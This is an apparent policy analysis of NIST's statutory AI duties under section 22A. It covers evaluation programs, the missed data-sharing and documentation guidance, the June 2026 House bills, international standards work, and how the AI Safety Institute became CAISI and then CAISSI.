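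NIST does not sort its output by subsection, so gaps are hard to establish, but its evaluation programs focus on benchmarks and omit several areas Congress listed. None measures chips designed for AI, though Congress made that a duty in 2022. None tests how well people can keep control of an AI system or produces standards for documenting models. AITE keeps its data sets secret, so they do little to fulfill (b)(2), which concerns data that researchers and developers can use.

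### Capacity

The main doubt about this work is whether NIST has the means to do it at a useful scale. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a foundation to support the agency's AI mandate. NIST's own plans also hint at limited resources. The ARIA design document makes any expansion to broader risks depend on "available resources". The AITE road map from NIST (2026) projects hundreds of tests, but makes the pace depend on "capacity and levels of engagement". In the early phases, NIST will choose data sets partly by how easy they are to add.

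NIST plans to grow in phases, have outsiders supply the data and models, and eventually automate the whole process. This could work well for AITE, where a computer can score yes-or-no answers. It would help much less with ARIA, which needs people to use the applications and trained annotators to read the conversations. Greenberg and colleagues acknowledge that such studies may need substantial investment in specialized labor.

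Participation is voluntary, and more money would not solve the problem of low turnout. Most registrants for the generative AI pilot never took part.

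## What became of the data set and data-sharing guidance due by January 2022?

Congress left NIST free to choose its evaluation programs, but subsections (e) and (f) of section 22A required the Director to develop guidance on data sharing and best practices for documenting training data sets by January 1, 2022. NIST appears to have issued neither. The closest match to the best practices is a draft standard that NIST released in July 2026, four and a half years after the deadline, and it leaves out two things Congress asked for. A month earlier, the House Science Committee had approved a bill that would repeal the documentation requirement.

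### What each document had to contain

The guidance under (e) had to offer partnership models that make sharing worthwhile, because organizations with useful data often have good reasons not to share it. A hospital that shares scans takes on privacy risks, and a manufacturer may end up helping its competitors.

The best practices under (f) had to include metadata standards, along with privacy and security standards for data about people. Congress listed the metadata to cover, such as a data set's origins and authorized uses, and the Director could add to that list.

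NIST had to work with outside organizations on both sets of guidance. Neither subsection required it to publish the results or send them to Congress, so it could in theory have written the guidance and kept it internal, though companies and agencies could not have used it then.

### What the public record shows

As of March 2026, NIST's public list of its AI assignments included five directions from the 2020 Act but neither data document. The omission is weak evidence on its own, because the list also has no separate entry for taking part in standards development, which subsection (d) requires and NIST does.

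The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, made a broader inventory in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), identifying 94 AI requirements in federal laws, executive orders and guidance. Its entries for NIST include the mission, the risk framework, standards work and outreach to stakeholders, but not (e) or (f). GAO counted only requirements that affected the whole government and still had work under way or to come. It could have left out a one-time document due in 2022 whether or not NIST had finished it, so the omission does not show that NIST failed to do so.

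NIST's Director once had to send Congress a three-year plan for the agency, with annual updates. Those reports might have shown what became of the data set and guidance, but Congress dropped the requirement in 2017, according to the notes in the U.S. Code.

NIST published a document on identifying and managing bias in AI in March 2022, two months after the deadline. It treats data sets as one source of bias, so it bears on which populations a data set covers, but it is not a standard for recording where data came from or what uses its owners have authorized.

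This record contains no sign of the data-sharing guidance required by subsection (e). Its absence also affects the National Science Foundation, because the U.S. Code requires the foundation's data-sharing advice to grantees to be consistent with NIST's guidance.

### The draft standard of July 2026

*Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) provides templates for describing data sets and models to the public. The draft is part of a NIST project that writes early versions of standards for outside bodies to develop. It goes further than (f) in one respect, covering data used to evaluate AI systems as well as data used to train them.

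The template for data sets has seven main fields. Only one, which identifies the data set, is compulsory for a developer that claims to follow the standard. Amironesei and Dunietz recommend the fields on composition and governance and make the other four optional. They also offer a more detailed "default profile" that makes composition and provenance compulsory. But the profile only recommends the entry on data sources, so a developer could comply by describing the size and format of the data without saying where it came from.

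In its *Extended Outline* (2025), an earlier stage of the draft, NIST's first request to reviewers was to comment on the templates, including which parts to make compulsory. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) supported voluntary, industry-led standards in its response. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights nonprofit, wanted clearer guidance on data governance and on documenting whole AI systems, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*. NIST left whole systems out of the July draft because it considers documentation practices at that level less mature.

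In their foreword, Amironesei and Dunietz explain that NIST chose the topic based on "community input" and cite demand from industry. The foreword does not mention section 22A, so NIST is not presenting the draft as its response to subsection (f).

The draft is also unfinished. NIST accepted comments until September 16, 2026 and described the next revision as "possibly final". After that revision, it plans to submit the text to a standards body as a proposal, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial Zero Draft for AI Documentation* (2026). That body can rewrite or reject the text, and NIST does not expect to maintain its own version afterward.

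### Filling in the fields for ImageNet

ImageNet is a collection of about 14 million labeled pictures, which researchers at Princeton and Stanford introduced in 2009. It did much to start the current wave of AI. The table lists ImageNet's details for each item in (f) and shows where each would go in the default profile of NIST's draft.

| Item in (f) | Entry for ImageNet | Place in the 2026 draft |
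|---|---|---|
| Origins | Pictures from internet searches, with labels from paid online workers | "Data Sources" (recommended) |
| Intent behind its creation | Training and testing software that recognizes objects | "Intended Task" (recommended if the data set has a defined task) |
| Authorized uses | Non-commercial research and education | "License" (compulsory if outsiders can get the data on set terms) |
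| Populations included and excluded | About 45 percent of the pictures with a known location came from the United States, and about 3 percent from China and India together | No field |
| Privacy and security standards | The ImageNet team blurred faces in the most widely used version in 2021 | Fields for disclosing personal data, but no standards for protecting it |

The first two entries are easy to fill in, but authorized use is harder because the ImageNet team does not own the copyright in the pictures. It can limit access to researchers, but it cannot grant the photographers' permission. Congress did not specify whose authorization the metadata should record. The draft handles this fairly well by recommending a separate entry for rights holders.

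The entry on populations required new research, a study by Google researchers in 2017, eight years after ImageNet's release. Before that, the entry would have had to say that nobody had checked. NIST's draft recommends mentioning such a gap under "Limitations" only if the developer already knows about it, so a developer that never looked would have nothing to report. Congress asked for the populations directly, which would push developers to find out.

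The training data for a commercial chatbot would be even harder to document, because it can include text from millions of websites. The draft allows a general description where there are too many sources to list. A company documenting a model may also relax the data set requirements for information it lacks or "cannot" reveal. It could therefore disclose very little about the data to the public and still conform to the standard.

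### What follows from a missed deadline

Subsections (e) and (f) still require NIST to issue both documents, even though the January 1, 2022 deadline has passed. In *Brock v. Pierce County* (1986), the Supreme Court held that the Labor Department could still act after missing a statutory deadline, because Congress had not specified a consequence for lateness. By the same reasoning, NIST can still issue both documents.

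A private party could try suing to make NIST produce the two documents. The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs most lawsuits against federal agencies, lets judges "compel agency action unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed". In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the Supreme Court limited such claims to a discrete action that the agency is legally required to take. The two documents fit that test well because they had fixed due dates. But NIST could argue that voluntary best practices are not "agency action", since the Act defines that term mainly by binding measures such as rules, orders and licenses.

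The bigger obstacle is probably standing, which requires a plaintiff to show a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a court order would likely fix. A photographer who found their pictures in a training set might sue NIST for not writing standards on authorized uses. But developers would be free to ignore those standards, so the photographer would struggle to show that NIST's failure caused the harm or that a court order would end it. A company looking for a data-sharing partner would have much the same problem.

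Even a plaintiff with standing might lose. In *In re Barr Laboratories* (1991), a federal appeals court refused to make the Food and Drug Administration speed up one company's applications, although the agency had missed its statutory deadline, because the order would only have moved that company ahead of others in the queue. NIST could similarly argue that writing the documents would take staff away from other AI work. Time to sue is also running short, since lawsuits against the government normally have to begin within six years. For these duties the limit would be the start of 2028, though courts have disagreed about whether it applies when an agency fails to act.

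Congress has better tools than any plaintiff, since either committee that oversees NIST could ask the Director about the documents at a hearing or request a GAO review.

### The two bills of June 2026

Brian Babin, the Republican chair of the House science committee, and Zoe Lofgren, its senior Democrat, introduced H.R. 9341, the *AI-Ready Federal Data Guidelines Act* (2026), on June 18, 2026. The bill would require NIST to develop voluntary guidelines to help federal agencies prepare data sets for training AI models. The guidelines would cover formatting, labeling, quality checks, documentation, maintenance and automated access.

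Most of those subjects would be new duties, but H.R. 9341 would cover less data than subsection (f), which applies to any data set used to train AI, including those of private companies. The bill concerns only data prepared by federal agencies. The bill's item on documentation calls for enough information to allow "appropriate interpretation and use" and does not mention origins, authorized uses or populations.

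The bill would also repeal (f), under the heading "Conforming amendment". Conforming amendments normally adjust older law to fit a new provision, but this one would end a duty that the bill only partly replaces. NIST would no longer have to develop best practices for private training data or privacy and security standards for data about people. The House Science Committee says it added a requirement that the guidelines align with privacy statutes. That would keep the guidelines consistent with existing law but would not require new standards. The committee's summary does not mention the repeal, so the reason for it is unclear.

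H.R. 9341 would be even easier to neglect than (f), because it sets no deadline. NIST would have to brief Congress on its progress every year for five years, but the first briefing would be due a year after the guidelines came out, so NIST would owe none if it never published them. The bill would also bar NIST from moving money from its other programs to pay for the work.

A Senate version would go further. Ted Budd, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence-Ready Data Act* (2026) in March. Under the bill, the White House science office would have agencies put NIST's guidelines into practice, according to Bloomberg Government's *Government to Ready Data for AI Firms in Bipartisan Senate Bill* (2026).

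The second House bill, H.R. 6461 or the READ AI Models Act, is mostly about models. Sarah McBride, a Democrat, introduced it with Jay Obernolte, a Republican. She argues that large companies often document their models in detail, while smaller teams may not have the staff to do so (Office of Rep. Sarah McBride, *McBride Introduces Bipartisan READ AI Models Act*). She proposes a "nutrition label" for AI models.

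The committee adopted a revised text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 6461* (2026). If Congress provides the money, it would require NIST to start a pilot program to produce a template for documenting models and "associated data". The template could include the developer's name and place of incorporation, the results of safety and bias evaluations, and the instructions that shape the model's behavior. The only listed item that directly describes the training data is its cutoff date. NIST would have to take public comments for at least 60 days and report to Congress within 12 months of starting the pilot, but the bill sets no deadline for starting it.

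The bill would extend the 2020 law more than repeat it. Model documentation is one of the optional subjects in (b)(1), and the bill would make a template compulsory. NIST has already drafted much of what the bill would require, since the July 2026 draft includes a template for documenting models, with eight main fields. The bill would mainly give that work a statutory basis and add a report to Congress.

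The committee approved H.R. 9341 by 29 votes to 0 and H.R. 6461 by 35 to 0. Neither bill would change subsection (e), so the duty to produce data-sharing guidance would remain in law.

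## What does NIST do in the making of AI standards?

NIST helps write AI standards but cannot adopt them. Its staff do research that standards depend on, comment on drafts in international committees, and coordinate the positions of federal agencies. Since 2025 they have also written early drafts for standards bodies to take over, including the July 2026 templates for documenting AI. Section 22A(d) requires NIST to participate in standards work, with the aim of trustworthy AI and open processes. The center's current mission has a different aim, US "dominance" of international standards.

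### How a standard is made

A guideline that NIST issues alone is not a formal standard, because a standard needs the approval of a recognized body, according to NIST's slide deck *The International AI Standards Landscape* (2026). Much of the work on AI standards happens in SC 42, a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Its members are countries, with one vote each.

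A full international standard typically takes about three years and goes through five stages:

1. **Proposal.** The members vote on whether to start a project. Most of those voting must approve, and at least five must promise experts.
2. **Working group.** The experts write a draft, and an editor keeps the text.
3. **Committee draft.** The member countries send comments, and the group revises the text until there is general agreement, which does not have to be unanimous.
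4. **Ballot.** The draft passes if two-thirds of the participating countries that vote are in favor and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.
5. **Publication.** ISO and IEC publish the standard and review it every few years.

The early stages can be slow. On October 29, 2024, SC 42 circulated a proposal for a technical specification on the risks of generative AI. A technical specification follows a shorter route than a full standard, but voting on whether to begin stayed open for 12 weeks, until January 22, 2025, according to ISO's *New Work Item Proposal* (2024). The project was on NIST's list of current contributions in March 2026.

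The United States votes in ISO through the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private nonprofit, not through NIST. A committee called INCITS/AI works out the US position on SC 42's projects. NIST is one participant in the committee and can be outvoted. The committee's officers come from industry. INCITS's *AI*, a page from around 2024, lists a vice chair from Google and an international representative from Microsoft.

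### What the law requires of agencies

Federal agencies had duties on standards long before section 22A. The *National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995* requires them to use standards from voluntary consensus bodies unless doing so would be unlawful or impractical. An agency that uses other standards must explain why to the White House budget office. Agencies must also help develop standards, but only when this serves the public interest and fits their missions, priorities and budgets.

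The Office of Management and Budget's *OMB Circular A-119* (2016) gives instructions to federal agencies on working with standards bodies. A body's process must be open, with due process, a route for appeals, decisions by consensus, and enough balance that no single interest dominates. Agency staff take part on an equal basis with other members and may vote and chair committees, but they should avoid even the appearance of undue influence. If a body is likely to publish a suitable standard in time, the agency should not write its own.

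| Provision | Who | Duty or power | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 act, on use | All federal agencies | Must use voluntary consensus standards | Not if unlawful or impractical |
| 1995 act, on participation | All federal agencies | Must help develop them | Only if in the public interest and compatible with mission and budget |
| Section 22A(d) | NIST | Must help develop AI standards and specifications | None |
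| Section 22A(b)(4) | NIST's Director | May "strategically engage" in voluntary consensus standards | Processes must be open, transparent and consensus-based |

Subsection (d) mainly requires NIST to take part in AI standards work. Under the 1995 act alone, a Director with a tight budget could lawfully have stayed out of it.

This work matters more because federal agencies have a duty to use consensus standards. If SC 42 publishes a standard on testing AI, a US agency that wants to require such tests in a contract must normally use that standard instead of writing its own. The text that NIST's experts debate in a working group can therefore become the government's default.

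### Two plans for engagement

NIST wrote its first plan for AI standards before section 22A existed, in response to the executive order of February 2019. *U.S. Leadership in AI* (Tabassi, Carnahan and colleagues, 2019) recommended that the government commit to deeper, more consistent and longer-term work on AI standards. NIST also wanted agencies to buy products based on standards, but it doubted whether the science was ready for some of the provisions under discussion.

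A congressional committee later told the Commerce Department to report on how it was carrying out the plan, according to NIST. The committee also wanted a clear career path for staff who work on AI standards. This was a practical concern because scientists who spend years in standards meetings publish less.

The second plan came out of President Biden's October 2023 executive order. In NIST's *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024), the agency ranked subjects by how urgent they were and how ready the science was:

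- **Ready for standards now:** terminology, testing methods, security and privacy, labeling of synthetic content, documentation, and plans for responding to incidents.
- **Needing more scientific work:** the energy use of AI models, data sets for testing, and ways of checking that a product meets other standards.
- **Needing foundational research:** interpretability, which means working out why a model produced a given result, and the design of systems in which people and AI make decisions together.

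NIST is waiting on the last group because it thinks a standard written ahead of the science may be unhelpful or even "technically incoherent". This is sensible, but it delays standards for interpretability, which matters a great deal for judging whether an advanced model is safe and is among the subjects furthest from having a standard.

NIST was due to report to the President on the plan within 180 days. The deadline fell in late January 2025, days after President Trump revoked the order that set it. NIST was still using the ranking's three groups in its March 2026 slides.

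Those slides also list 14 projects or series in SC 42 to which NIST contributes, on subjects that include synthetic data, reliability, red teaming, and human-machine teams. A fifteenth project, on the security of AI systems, belongs to another committee. NIST is the editor of one of these projects, a common format for reporting AI incidents. It also coordinates other federal agencies through a working group on AI standards.

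NIST also influences standards less directly, through its own publications. Some standards now refer to its AI Risk Management Framework. NIST has published "crosswalks", tables that match parts of the framework to parts of a standard, beginning with the ISO and IEC guidance on AI risk management. A company that follows one document can use the table to see how far it already meets the other.

### From a NIST draft to a standards body

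In March 2025 NIST began the Zero Drafts project, in which it writes a thorough draft standard and submits it to a standards body as a proposal. Dunietz, in *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, traces the project to two requests from people involved in AI standards, who wanted some standards as soon as possible and a much wider range of experts helping to write them. These requests conflict because consensus usually takes longer with more people. NIST therefore collects comments from the wider group first, so that the formal committee starts with a nearly complete text.

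NIST proposed four topics and chose documentation and testing, setting aside the labeling of synthetic content and a map of AI terms and system designs. The testing draft will give organizations a general framework for planning evaluations but will not cover specific methods. It was still an outline in July 2026. Comments on the outline closed in September 2025, according to NIST (2025).

The documentation draft has gone further, and its scope has narrowed. Its original topic was the characteristics of AI systems and data, described for the organizations that build and use them. By September 2025, NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI datasets* (2025) covered data sets and models but not whole systems. The July 2026 draft kept that scope and concentrated on documents for the public.

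Amironesei and Dunietz also fitted the draft's language to ISO and IEC conventions. The draft takes its definition of an AI system from an ISO and IEC standard rather than the 2020 Act. That definition lists "content" among the things a system can generate, while Congress named only predictions, recommendations and decisions. The international wording better suits a standard that covers chatbots and image generators.

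NIST's next step is to send its final version to INCITS/AI, which can propose it to SC 42 as a new project. Neither committee had received the draft when NIST published it, so all changes so far came from NIST and commenters.

It is too early to know whether the method saves time. NIST took 16 months from announcing the project to publishing a first full draft, and the formal process, with its own votes and comment periods, comes after that. The project will speed things up only if SC 42 accepts most of the text as written. Even if it doesn't, the project could help small companies and university labs contribute, since they can email comments to NIST far more easily than they can join an ISO committee.

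### Standards for AI agents

On February 17, 2026, the center, then called CAISI, launched a program on standards for AI agents, systems that need little supervision to carry out tasks such as managing email or shopping. According to NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, agents will be of limited use unless they can work with other companies' software and people trust them to do so. The center is working with NIST's Information Technology Laboratory and the National Science Foundation.

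The program has three parts. NIST is looking for gaps in existing standards and writing voluntary guidelines for industry to build on. The National Science Foundation is funding open-source protocols, the shared rules that let programs exchange requests and data. NIST is also researching how an AI agent can prove its identity and show whose authority it is acting on, according to NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). NIST asked for comments on agent security by March 9 and on identity by April 2, and planned to start meeting in April with industries that might use agents.

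These standards may matter well before anyone makes them compulsory. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised financial institutions to take part early, before the standards start to influence government purchasing and bank supervision.

The law covers agent protocols less clearly than SC 42's work. Companies often write them outside formal standards bodies. Anthropic, for example, released the Model Context Protocol in 2024 as a common way to connect models to outside tools. A protocol that one company controls is not a voluntary consensus standard, so (b)(4) would not obviously cover NIST's work on it. However, (b)(1) allows research on "voluntary standards" without requiring consensus, and the duty in (d) extends to "specifications". Together, these provisions probably cover the whole program.

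### Trustworthy standards or American dominance?

According to NIST, under its mission statement the center is to work with NIST staff to "ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards". In its 2024 plan, NIST wanted standards that people around the world would regard as favoring no nation. Congress did not amend subsection (d) between the two documents, so the statutory purpose is still trustworthy AI and open processes.

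The argument for dominance rests on the influence of international standards in other countries. Members of the World Trade Organization must normally base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, as the Office of Management and Budget explains, so a text that SC 42 adopts may become part of foreign law. If the text matches how American companies already work, they can sell abroad without redesigning their products. Other governments know this, and an American withdrawal would not leave the process neutral. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration called for US officials to use standards bodies to "counter authoritarian influence". The trade association ACT also warns about China's growing role in these bodies in its *Technical Standards and Artificial Intelligence*.

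But ACT opposes using standards bodies to impose "unilateral U.S. interests", because it expects this to weaken American leadership over time. The voting rules support that view. More than 35 countries, including China, Germany and Japan, sent experts to SC 42's meeting in Singapore in April 2026, and the United States needs many of their votes to pass anything. In 2017, experts from allied countries including Germany and Japan resisted two encryption methods that the US National Security Agency had put forward at ISO, because they suspected the agency knew how to break them. ISO's committee later dropped both. Companies abroad can also ignore a standard they distrust.

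Whether the two aims are compatible depends on what "dominance" means. If it means sending the most experts, doing the best research and offering the best first drafts, NIST can pursue it and still obey the statute. Congress used the word "strategically" in (b)(4), which suggests that it expected NIST to consider national interests. If dominance means controlling the result or shutting rivals out, it conflicts with both subsections and with the budget office's requirement of balance. A standard made that way might not qualify as one that US agencies have to use.

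The harder conflict is over what a standard should require. A strict standard on safety testing might make AI more trustworthy but slow American developers and reduce their sales. The purpose in (d) supports the strict version, while the center's mission, which includes guarding against "burdensome" foreign regulation, could support a weaker one. The statute prevails over a mission statement, but outsiders would have trouble enforcing it. ISO working groups do not normally publish their drafts or debates, so few outsiders would know which version NIST's experts had supported.

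## How was the AI Safety Institute created, and how has it changed since?

The Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute in a press release in November 2023. President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023 prompted the announcement but did not create the institute, so the institute could outlast the order. In a public statement in June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the institute a new name and mission, including the goal of US "dominance" in AI standards.

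### The acts in order

| Date | Who acted | Instrument | Authority cited | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 30, 2023 | President Biden | Executive Order 14110 | The Constitution and laws in general | Gave AI tasks to Commerce and NIST |
| November 1, 2023 | Commerce Department | Press release | The President's direction | Announced the institute |
| November 2, 2023 | NIST | Federal Register notice | Specific sections of the U.S. Code | Set up the institute's consortium |
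| January 20, 2025 | President Trump | Executive Order 14148 | The Constitution and laws in general | Revoked Order 14110 |
| January 23, 2025 | President Trump | Executive Order 14179 | The Constitution and laws in general | Ordered a review of actions taken under Order 14110 |
| June 2025 | Secretary Lutnick | Public statement | The President's direction | Turned AISI into CAISI |
| July 2025 | White House | AI Action Plan | Order 14179 | Gave CAISI tasks by name |
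| May 29, 2026 | NIST | Federal Register notice | The 2020 Act, Order 14179 and the Action Plan | Renamed the consortium |
| September 29, 2026 | President Trump | Executive order | The Constitution and laws in general | Replaced "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in agency documents |
| By October 12, 2026 | Commerce or NIST | Not clear | Not clear | Turned CAISI into CAISSI |

NIST cited an AI statute only in its two notices about the consortium, a group of outside organizations that do research with the agency.

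### What the 2023 order contained

Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), does not mention an AI safety institute. The closest it comes is a line in its statement of principles saying that safe AI requires "policies, institutions" and other means of testing systems before use.

In section 4.1(a), the President gave the work to the Secretary of Commerce, "acting through" NIST's Director, and set a deadline of 270 days, which fell in late July 2024. NIST had to:

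- write a companion to its AI Risk Management Framework for generative AI;
- write a similar companion to its guidance on secure software development;
- start an initiative on benchmarks for AI capabilities that could cause harm, such as in cybersecurity and biosecurity;
- issue guidelines to help developers run red-team tests;
- help make testbeds available.

Other sections assigned NIST work on privacy techniques, the screening of synthetic DNA orders, and tools for managing the risks of the government's own AI.

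Section 12 of President Biden's order established a White House AI Council. The order also required the Secretary of Homeland Security to set up an AI Safety and Security Board under a named section of the Homeland Security Act, and the Secretary of Energy to establish an office to coordinate AI work. It did not tell Commerce to create a new body, so the decision to handle NIST's tasks through a new institute was formally the department's own.

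The President cited no statute for NIST's main tasks. He required agencies to carry out the whole order "consistent with applicable law" and subject to available appropriations.

The order's compulsory reporting rules had a separate legal basis, the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial supply for national defense. Section 4.2 required the Secretary of Commerce to use the act to make companies report on their most powerful models. Until the Secretary set a different threshold, this covered any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Companies would have to describe how they protected a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) and share the results of red-team tests. NIST was to write the guidance for those tests, but the order did not give NIST, or any office inside it, the power to demand the reports.

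### A press release and a notice

The Commerce Department announced the institute two days later, according to Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023). The department's press release, *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, opens with "At the Direction of President Biden". The institute would support the department's duties under the order, according to MeriTalk's *NIST to Launch AI Safety Institute*. It would help develop standards for testing models and marking AI-generated content, and give researchers places to test for new risks. Akin Gump also lists reducing algorithmic discrimination and protecting privacy among the institute's tasks.

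The exact date the institute was created is unclear. NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*, a bulletin from early 2024, describes it in one sentence as an office that "will be established" and in another as one that "was established". A signed organization order would settle the date, but Commerce's public list included none for an AI office.

The consortium is better documented. On November 2, 2023, NIST published *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium*, a notice signed by an official in its executive secretariat. NIST invited companies, universities, nonprofits and other agencies to offer expertise, data or models. Those it chose would sign a joint research agreement, called a CRADA. The consortium was to work on nine subjects, several of them taken almost directly from the order, including red teaming and benchmarks for dangerous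 capabilities.

The notice ends with a line listing NIST's legal authority. The first entry, 15 U.S.C. 3710a, is the general law that lets federal laboratories sign CRADAs. The second, 278h-1, is section 22A. The last two, written as "272b and 272c", presumably refer to subsections (b) and (c) of section 2 of the NIST Act, which list NIST's functions and activities.

All four entries are older than the order. NIST described the consortium as "in service of" the order's priorities but cited authority from Congress to run it, so that authority did not depend on the order, which was revoked in January 2025. The line covers only NIST's power to sign research agreements for the consortium, not its power to have an AI Safety Institute.

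The institute grew quickly over the next year. Secretary Gina Raimondo named Elizabeth Kelly as its first director and Elham Tabassi, who had worked on NIST's 2019 plan for AI standards, as chief technology officer. In May 2024 Raimondo published a strategy for the institute and announced plans for a global network of similar bodies, according to the Commerce Department's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*. By then the institute had a presence in the San Francisco area. The consortium had about 280 members by the order's first anniversary, according to the department.

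President Biden eventually gave the institute a role by name in October 2024, when he signed the national security memorandum on AI that Order 14110 had called for. The memorandum made the institute the government's primary point of contact with AI developers for voluntary testing, but it was still only an instruction to the executive branch.

### Why revocation did not close the institute

In October 2024, supporters of the institute warned that a new president could dismantle it by revoking Order 14110, as Donald Trump had promised to do. They wanted Congress to protect it by law.

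President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, but the institute stayed open. According to a note in *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)*, the revocation is in section 2(ggg) of Executive Order 14148, as one item in a long list of Biden-era actions.

The supporters were wrong about how revocation works. Revoking an order cancels what the order did, and Order 14110 had not created the institute or given NIST any power. The White House AI Council lost its legal basis that day because only section 12 of the order had established it. The institute lost its assignments and its political sponsor but kept its staff and agreements, and NIST kept every power it had under the NIST Act.

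But they were right that the institute was vulnerable. Three days later, in Executive Order 14179, President Trump told his advisers on science, national security, and AI and crypto to review "immediately" all actions taken under the revoked order (Federal Register, 2025). Agencies were then to suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with the new policy of promoting American leadership in AI. The institute was an obvious candidate for review because Commerce had said it was setting it up at President Biden's direction. No statute would have stopped officials from closing it under that review, and it survived because the new administration decided to keep it.

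For a few months it was not clear that the administration would keep the institute. Kelly left in February 2025, and the institute had no part in that month's AI summit in Paris, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). News reports that NIST might dismiss up to 500 employees then raised fears that the institute would lose much of its staff. The reported cuts were aimed at people on probation, the initial period of a federal job in which dismissal is easier, and an office little more than a year old naturally had many of them. The institute survived, but the episode points to a risk that a law naming the office would only partly reduce, since an agency can keep an office open with very few staff.

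### The institute becomes CAISI

Axios reported in late May 2025 that the administration planned to rename the office the Center for AI Safety and Leadership. An early draft of the press release gave it largely the same responsibilities as before. Days later, Lutnick announced a different name without the word "Safety", the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

The stated authority took the same form as in 2023. NIST's slides for its outside advisory committee describe the change as a plan that Lutnick announced "under the direction of President Trump" (NIST, 2025). Under the plan, the center would stay inside NIST and work with the Information Technology Laboratory.

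Much of the institute's 2023 mission, including work on algorithmic discrimination, privacy and the marking of AI-generated content, is missing from the center's current list of tasks. The center became the main contact in government for AI companies. It is to test commercial models for "demonstrable" risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, assess foreign systems for hidden weaknesses, and oppose foreign regulation that the administration considers excessive. At an awards ceremony a few days earlier, Lutnick had said that people wanted somewhere to ask whether a model was safe, but "we're not going to regulate it" (quoted in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*).

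How much the institute changed is debatable. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie described the center as continuing the institute's "core mission under a new name". MacKenzie's organization, Americans for Responsible Innovation, campaigns for AI safeguards and had an interest in presenting the center as a bipartisan project. Still, the description fits the testing work fairly well. Voluntary tests of advanced models for national security risks were central to the institute in 2024 and remained so. The center's role as "primary point of contact" also matches the institute's role in President Biden's 2024 memorandum. The goals changed more. In 2023 the Commerce Department wanted to make AI safer for the public, and by 2025 it also wanted to help American companies win in AI.

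### The Action Plan and the renamed consortium

Order 14179 also called for an action plan on AI, which the White House published in July 2025. Under the plan, CAISI was to work with developers to evaluate advanced models for national security risks, assess the systems of US adversaries, and study whether Chinese models repeat the Communist Party's positions. It was also to bring agencies and researchers together at least twice a year to compare evaluation methods, and to recruit leading AI researchers.

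The first two tasks were already in Lutnick's June mission, so the plan mainly gave them the President's backing. Like an executive order, an action plan cannot add to NIST's legal powers. But the plan named the center, which made it harder to neglect because senior officials would now expect results from it.

In a notice of May 29, 2026, NIST (2026) also renamed the consortium the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium, changed the scope of its research and invited new members. NIST now cited its "directives" under the 2020 Act, Order 14179 and the Action Plan as its authority. The executive documents were new, but NIST had cited the 2020 Act from the start, in the form of section 22A.

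In 2023, the consortium's new measurement science was meant to promote the "development and responsible use of safe and trustworthy AI". The 2026 notice keeps the sentence but shortens this phrase to "the development and use of AI". Congress did not make the same edit to section 22A, under which optional measurement research must still serve trustworthy AI. NIST cannot remove that condition by changing a notice, and work that ignored trustworthiness altogether would need another legal basis, such as the broad lists in section 2 of the NIST Act.

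In practice, NIST has kept much of the earlier program. According to its *AI Consortium FAQs*, it is restarting a group on chemical and biological security. Other groups work on the draft standard for AI testing and on methods for the ARIA program, and one is studying weaknesses of language models with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. NIST expected activities to "resume in earnest" in August 2026, which suggests that the consortium had been fairly quiet until then.

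### From CAISI to CAISSI

President Trump's order of September 29, 2026, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, cites only the authority that "the Constitution and the laws" give the President. It covers agencies' correspondence, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents.

According to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), the order defines "Super Intelligence" using the 2020 Act's definition of "artificial intelligence" in 15 U.S.C. 9401(3). AI developers usually use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical system that outperforms people at almost everything, but in the center's documents the term can cover software as ordinary as a spam filter.

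The definition may still change. The President gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, so the draft was due in late November. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, describes the existing legal definitions as unchanged "for now". The draft could become a proposal to Congress, but only Congress can amend section 9401. Ted Lieu, a Democratic representative from California, predicted in December that Congress would not adopt the President's term for AI in general.

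The center's own name change is the least documented change in the series. NIST's page for the center gives the new name without dating the change or citing authority for it. The mission there is nearly the same as in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". However, the 2025 mission had the center work with the Information Technology Laboratory on standards, while the present one mentions only "NIST staff". This may be only an edit, but it leaves the center freer to work with other parts of the agency. The same page still uses the old name in a link to a "CAISI Assessment" of a Chinese model released in June 2026.

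The center's output has changed less than its name. According to NIST, the center is taking comments until February 22, 2027 on draft practices for evaluating "SI-Driven Uplift". Uplift is the extra ability a model gives someone to do a task, such as planning a cyberattack. Three years earlier, President Biden had asked NIST for guidance on evaluating harmful capabilities, in an order that has since been revoked.

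### Who leads the center

No statute creates the post of institute director, so the Secretary of Commerce can fill it without the Senate's consent. No law sets the director's term or requires the department to replace a director who leaves.

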